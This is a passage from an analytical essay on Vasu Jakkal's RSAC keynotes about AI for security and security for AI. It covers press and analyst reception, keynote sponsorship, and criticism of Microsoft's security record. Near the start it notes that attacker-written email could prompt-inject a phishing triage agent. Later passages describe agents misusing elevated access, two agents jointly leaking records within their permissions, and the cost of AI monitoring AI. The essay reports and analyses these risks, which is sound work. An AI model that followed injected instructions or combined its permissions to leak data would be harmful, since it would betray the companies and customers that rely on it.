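In Jakkal's framing, a security agent is both a use of AI for security and a system that security for AI has to protect. Microsoft's phishing triage agent has to read email that attackers may have written, so they could use prompt injection to make it work in their favour. Human review is a weak safeguard, since people who saw the agent's wrong verdicts in Bono's trial often missed the malicious emails too. If a company gives AI for security to one team and security for AI to another, it could easily be unclear which team is responsible for such an agent.

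Attackers' own use of AI falls under neither "AI for security" nor "security for AI". For example, a caller might use a clone of a director's voice to ask a finance clerk for an urgent payment. The company has no AI system to protect, and its best defence is a rule that staff must call back on a known number. Jakkal treated such attacks as a reason to pursue both AI for security and security for AI. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) treats them as a separate area of work. Its draft *Cyber AI Profile*, published in December 2025, has three parts: "Secure" covers protecting AI systems, "Defend" covers using AI in defence, and "Thwart" covers resisting attacks that use AI.

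NIST's version is a better checklist. A company could follow Jakkal's two-part advice by buying a security agent and locking down its chatbot, and still have no rule about calling back to verify a request.

AI systems can also cause harm without being attacked. INFORMS describes companies whose agents repeated a flawed instruction endlessly or used the wrong software interface with elevated access. In some systems, one agent's error affected another agent's decision before anyone noticed the problem.

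An agent that fails in this way is not a double agent, because no attacker has manipulated it. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) would class the failure as an AI safety problem, since AI safety concerns whether a system's behaviour stays in line with human values. The report reserves AI security for protection against threats. Jakkal's framing can cover the failure only through governance, her demand that agents do what people intend.

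Still, many of the same precautions help. An agent without elevated access can do less damage if it uses the wrong interface, whether because of an attacker or a flawed instruction.

### Controlling and checking many agents

Jakkal's vision depends on large numbers of agents, some of which would check others. On the morning of her 2025 keynote, two judges at RSAC's start-up contest questioned this approach while speaking to contestants. ITPro reported no direct answer to either judge.

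Niloofar Razi, an investor, compared AI to Frankenstein's monster, which does not always do what its creator asks. If a company launches many agents that learn from each other, she asked, "how do you control the chaos?" Jakkal's keynote that afternoon offered a partial answer, which was to give agents identities and apply least privilege. But limits on individual agents do not necessarily control what they do together. One agent may have permission to read customer records and pass summaries to a second, which has permission to email people outside the company. Together they can leak the records without either exceeding its permissions. A map of the connections between agents could reveal this danger if someone examines combinations of agents as well as single ones.

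Paul Kocher, an independent researcher, objected to the cost of using AI to check AI. He said computing costs and power use could rise without end if every query sets off more queries to check its inputs and outputs.

Whether they do depends on the cost of each check. Let the original query cost 1, and let the checks on any query cost a fraction *r* of that query. If the system checks the checks as well, and continues forever, the total is

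1 + *r* + *r*<sup>2</sup> + *r*<sup>3</sup> + … = 1/(1 − *r*), for *r* below 1.

*r* is 0.1 if a small model checks the input and the output at 5% of the original query's cost each. Even endless layers of checking then raise the total by only about 11%. But if each check costs as much as the original query, *r* is 2, every new layer costs twice as much as the one before, and Kocher is right. A company could stop after one layer, but it would still pay three times the original cost.

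Patel argued in his keynote that AI models have to be tested at machine scale because human testers cannot keep up. That is a reason to accept some of the cost, but companies may still be unable to afford it. Ordinary software can do part of the work much more cheaply. Checking whether the travel agent has permission to send email takes almost no computing power. Working out whether a particular email has anything to do with travel is harder, and may still require a second AI system or a person.

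## How the talks were received

Most published responses to Jakkal's keynotes only report what she said. Expel published the only known review that judges one of the talks, though others may exist in podcasts or on social media. Industry analysts commented more on Security Copilot and the RSA Conference as a whole than on the keynotes. The harshest criticism, from a US government board and a senator, was of Microsoft's own security rather than Jakkal's speeches.

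### Similar claims from rivals in 2023

CRN, a trade publication for companies that resell technology, included Jakkal in its list of five big statements from the 2023 conference. She spoke of "Industrial Revolution 5.0" and said ChatGPT had reached 100 million users in three months, compared with seven years for the internet and 16 for mobile phones. The comparison favors ChatGPT because its users already had the phones and internet connections that people once had to wait for. It also measures popularity, which is weak evidence that AI helps defenders.

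Two rivals on the list made nearly the same case as Jakkal, whose argument depended on data. Lee Klarich, chief product officer of Palo Alto Networks, called security "a winnable battle" and said AI was most powerful when driven by "great data". Cisco's Jeetu Patel said that people could no longer handle attacks at "human scale", and that good security AI needs a model, data and a well-designed user experience.

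All three companies sold products that collect security data from customers, so each stood to gain if buyers believed that data decides the contest, though the three may also agree because they are right. They differed mainly in emphasis. Klarich wanted vendors to prescribe a path instead of offering "100 different options", and Patel credited ChatGPT's success to its ease of use. Jakkal talked more about the shortage of people.

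Michael Sentonas, president of the security company CrowdStrike, was more cautious at the same event. He said that 71% of the incidents his company investigated in 2022 involved no malware, and he told the audience to separate attackers' real methods from "the marketing", meaning the promises of vendors on the show floor to block malware automatically. He did not mention Jakkal, and his warning applies only loosely to Security Copilot because it was a tool for investigating attacks. Sentonas recommended threat hunting, a service CrowdStrike sells, in which people search for intruders that automatic tools have missed.

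Expel's reviewer, Andy Rodger, wrote that Jakkal "masterfully" combined AI with the conference's official theme, "Stronger Together". He found it "refreshing to hear" that AI would take over repetitive work from junior analysts. Jakkal was recommending something his employer sells. Expel monitors other companies' systems for attacks, and Rodger added that its own bots, Josie and Ruxie, already did this kind of work. He did not test her claim that AI would tilt the balance toward defenders.

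### What reporters picked out from 2024 to 2026

ITPro emphasised the dangers in its report on the 2024 talk. It repeated, without checking, Jakkal's claims that attacks on identities had grown tenfold in a year and that cybercrime would have the world's third-largest GDP if it were a country. The second claim compares unlike things, because GDP measures what a country produces, while estimates of cybercrime usually measure damage, including lost work and repairs. ITPro also used her word "unprecedented" in its headline. Jakkal joked that "Tomorrow's going to be unprecedented again" when she admitted to overusing the word in an interview with Futurum Group that week.

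Jakkal argued both for using AI in security and for securing AI agents, and in 2025 two publications each emphasized one of these points. ITPro quoted her view that security was "definitely the most serious use case" for AI, alongside Patel's remark that security had become one of the largest accelerators of AI adoption. Friedman, writing for the policy news service Inside Cybersecurity, led with the need to secure agents.

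ITPro mentioned observability in its 2026 headline. Acohido wrote that Jakkal had "set the scale" for the conference with IDC's projection of 1.3 billion agents, and used the number to introduce two tasks, defending with AI and securing AI. He did not ask how IDC reached the figure or what it counted as an agent. He said the week's "most unexpected signal" was a conversation about leadership with Jacinda Ardern, New Zealand's former prime minister. Acohido disclosed that he had used Claude and ChatGPT for research and early structuring, but said the analysis and final writing were his own.

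ITPro's reports on the three talks quote no outside experts on Jakkal's claims, so they are good evidence of what she said but not of whether specialists believed it.

### What analysts thought of the product and the conference

When Microsoft announced Security Copilot in March 2023, the research firm Forrester credited it with being the first company to make AI for security operations "real", while dismissing most rival "AI analysts" as marketing (*Generative AI Goes Mainstream In Security With Microsoft Security Copilot*). The day after Jakkal's RSA talk that April, S&P Global's *Microsoft, OpenAI partnership provides cybersecurity's generative AI moment* (2023) reported that the product had captured the industry's attention.

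Forrester also had several reservations:

- Attackers would eventually get into Security Copilot and use it themselves. An analyst can ask which machines lack an important update, and so can an intruder who has taken over the analyst's account.
- Analysts would stop asking questions if they expected wrong answers. Microsoft's own demonstration included a mistake about "Windows 9", a version that never existed. It showed how users could correct the assistant, but trainees may not know enough to spot an error.
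- The tool could not make up for poor security. A company that keeps few logs gives it little to analyse, and one that struggles to install updates may get recommendations it already knows about and cannot carry out.
- Customers would lose interest once the novelty wore off if the product didn't make them faster or better.

Microsoft partly answered the last point with later trials, in which speed and accuracy improved on most tasks. The point about poor security is harder to answer, because poor security limits how much AI can help the organisations that most need help.

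Forrester's analysts were less impressed by RSAC 2026. They wrote in their review that agentic AI "felt pasted into" old advice about identity and data security, some of which could have come from 2006, and that the advice in the main keynotes often boiled down to "You have to secure AI!" They singled out a Microsoft panel of security chiefs that ended up discussing cloud migration and hypothetical uses of AI, but they did not name Jakkal or her keynote.

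Part of the criticism still applies to her talk. She said that organisations must secure agents with "the same vigilance that we use to secure people", which is familiar advice applied to a new kind of user. Her proposal for agents that continuously find and fix attack paths was more specific. Familiar advice can still be what an audience needs, however. When Forrester's analysts presented their own framework for securing agents, attendees asked mostly about identity and access, which Jakkal had stressed since 2025.

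Forrester's observations on jobs fit Jakkal's argument less well. She had cited 3.4 million unfilled security jobs in 2023 and 4 million in 2024 as a reason to adopt AI. The analysts wrote that by 2026 a shortage of open positions had overtaken the shortage of staff. They based this on what they heard at one conference, and a company can still have too few security staff if it lacks the money to hire more. But if the observation holds more widely, Jakkal can no longer use vacancy figures to show why defenders need AI.

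### Whether the keynote places came with sponsorship

Microsoft's place on a main stage almost certainly came with its sponsorship, although the conference organiser, RSAC, does not say so explicitly. *RSA Conference 2023 Opens in San Francisco* (RSAC, 2023) describes the West Stage as a venue for "sponsor keynotes, panels and esteemed guest speakers", and *RSA Conference 2024 Opens in San Francisco* (RSAC, 2024) and RSAC (2025) use almost the same words. The other main stage was for "highly coveted" sessions by industry experts. RSAC listed Jakkal among the West Stage speakers in 2023, and she spoke there in 2025. Microsoft Security was a sponsor in all four years and was in the top tier, Diamond, in 2025 and 2026.

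Speaking on the West Stage does not prove that a speaker's employer paid, since comedians and scientists appeared there as guests. However, RSA Conference billed the 2025 talk as "Keynote: Microsoft Security", with the company's name above the title. Ten of the 16 companies in the top two sponsorship tiers that year had someone on the list of keynote speakers that RSAC published before the event, while none of the gold or silver sponsors did. Large companies are more likely both to buy expensive sponsorships and to employ well-known speakers, which could explain some of the difference.

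Alan Shimel, who runs a media company and an event held alongside the conference, wrote more directly in Security Boulevard's *RSAC* (2018) that paying sponsors received the "overwhelming majority" of the 19 or 20 keynote slots and chose their own speakers. His account is old, but he was defending the conference and had little reason to exaggerate.

RSAC denies selling places in its ordinary programme. Britta Glade, who oversees the conference's content, wrote in *Mythbusters* that presentations "are not up for bid" and that volunteer reviewers reject anything resembling a sales pitch. RSAC's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a similar independent committee. Both pages discuss people who apply to speak through an open call, so they do not contradict Shimel.

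Jakkal's appearances on the main stage are therefore no evidence that independent experts thought well of her arguments. The same is true of most of the rivals she resembled in 2023, since all five companies in CRN's article were sponsors that year. Sponsorship doesn't make an argument wrong either, because a sponsor can accurately describe a real danger while selling a product to counter it.

The keynotes seem to have been closer to arguments than to product launches. ITPro's reports on the 2024 and 2026 talks mention no Microsoft security product by name, although reporters may have left the names out. Microsoft promoted its products around the talks. In its preview of the 2023 conference, it promised to introduce visitors to Security Copilot, and Jakkal's write-up combined the keynote with product news. The commercial interest shows most clearly in the remedies she proposed. For example,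 her 2026 call for an observability control plane matched Agent 365, a product Microsoft already had.

### Criticism of Microsoft as the messenger

On 2 April 2024, five weeks before Jakkal's talk on securing AI, the US Cyber Safety Review Board published its report on a Chinese state intrusion into Microsoft's email service. The hackers had breached 22 organisations in 2023 and targeted hundreds of people, including the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, according to Claims Journal (2024). The Board concluded that Microsoft's corporate practices had "deprioritized" investment in security.

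Schneier (2024) reproduced the Board's main findings in *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack*. The Board called the intrusion "preventable" and Microsoft's security culture "inadequate". It found that other cloud providers had safeguards that Microsoft lacked. It also found that Microsoft did not notice that hackers had stolen its "cryptographic crown jewels", a signing key that let them forge proof of identity, until a customer reported something odd.

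The Board also criticised how Microsoft had informed the public. In September 2023 the company published an explanation of how the intrusion had probably happened. It admitted to the Board in November that the explanation was inaccurate, but did not correct it until 12 March 2024, after repeated questions. Jakkal gave her second Microsoft Secure keynote the next day.

These findings weaken Jakkal's arguments about AI where they depend on trust in Microsoft, but do not refute them. She told Futurum Group that the company processed 78 trillion security signals a day, up from 8 trillion when she joined in 2020, but a customer noticed this intrusion before Microsoft did. One missed intrusion does not make the data useless, but it shows that a company can collect so much and still overlook a serious attack.

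Microsoft's reply was the Secure Future Initiative, a programme to improve its own security. The company announced it in November 2023, before the Board had finished its work, and expanded it on 3 May 2024, four days before Jakkal's RSA keynote. In the Futurum interview she gave three principles: products should be secure by design, their protections should be on by default, and Microsoft should keep improving how it runs its systems. The work covered six areas:

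1. Protecting identities and secrets such as passwords and keys.
2. Securing every tenant, meaning each separate area of the cloud, including those used only for tests, and isolating the systems that serve customers.
3. Securing networks.
4. Securing the systems on which engineers write and build software.
5. Monitoring for threats.
6. Responding to attacks and fixing flaws faster.

Several of these match the Board's findings. For example, better protection for keys addresses the theft, and better monitoring addresses the failure to notice it. To address culture, Microsoft also promised a deputy security chief for every product line and changes to how it hires and rewards staff. Jakkal said security now came above new features. She attributed the expansion to more severe threats and to Midnight Blizzard, a group behind a separate intrusion into Microsoft's corporate email. Neither she nor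 her interviewers mentioned the Board. One interviewer, Will Townsend, called the initiative "a blueprint that any organization can adopt", though there had been little time to see results.

Senator Ron Wyden was still criticizing Microsoft in September 2025, when he wrote to the Federal Trade Commission blaming the company's "gross cybersecurity negligence" for ransomware attacks on hospitals and other critical services. He said default settings in Windows were partly responsible. Reuters' *US Senator Wyden pushes FTC to investigate Microsoft for 'gross cybersecurity negligence'* (2025) reports that he compared the company to "an arsonist selling firefighting services to their victims". Security Boulevard's *Wyden Asks FTC to Investigate Microsoft's 'Gross Cybersecurity Negligence'* reports that he accused Microsoft of building a multibillion-dollar business in extra security services instead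 of delivering secure software.

Wyden did not single out Jakkal, but she ran the business he criticized. His objection is that a company that earns money from add-on protection has less reason to make the basic product safe. The Secure Future Initiative addresses his complaint about Windows if Microsoft does turn protections on by default. It does not settle his complaint about the business, because Microsoft can make its software safer and still charge extra to defend it.

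Analysts at the 2024 conference had asked Jakkal a related question, about whether customers should rely entirely on one supplier. She replied that Microsoft's experience of building operating systems and identity systems helps it defend them, and that customers struggle to connect dozens of separate tools. She also said that more than 700,000 customers already used four or more of its security products. Strong sales don't remove the risk of relying on one supplier. If hackers can forge a Microsoft sign-in, they may get past both a company's email system and any security tools that trust the same sign-in.
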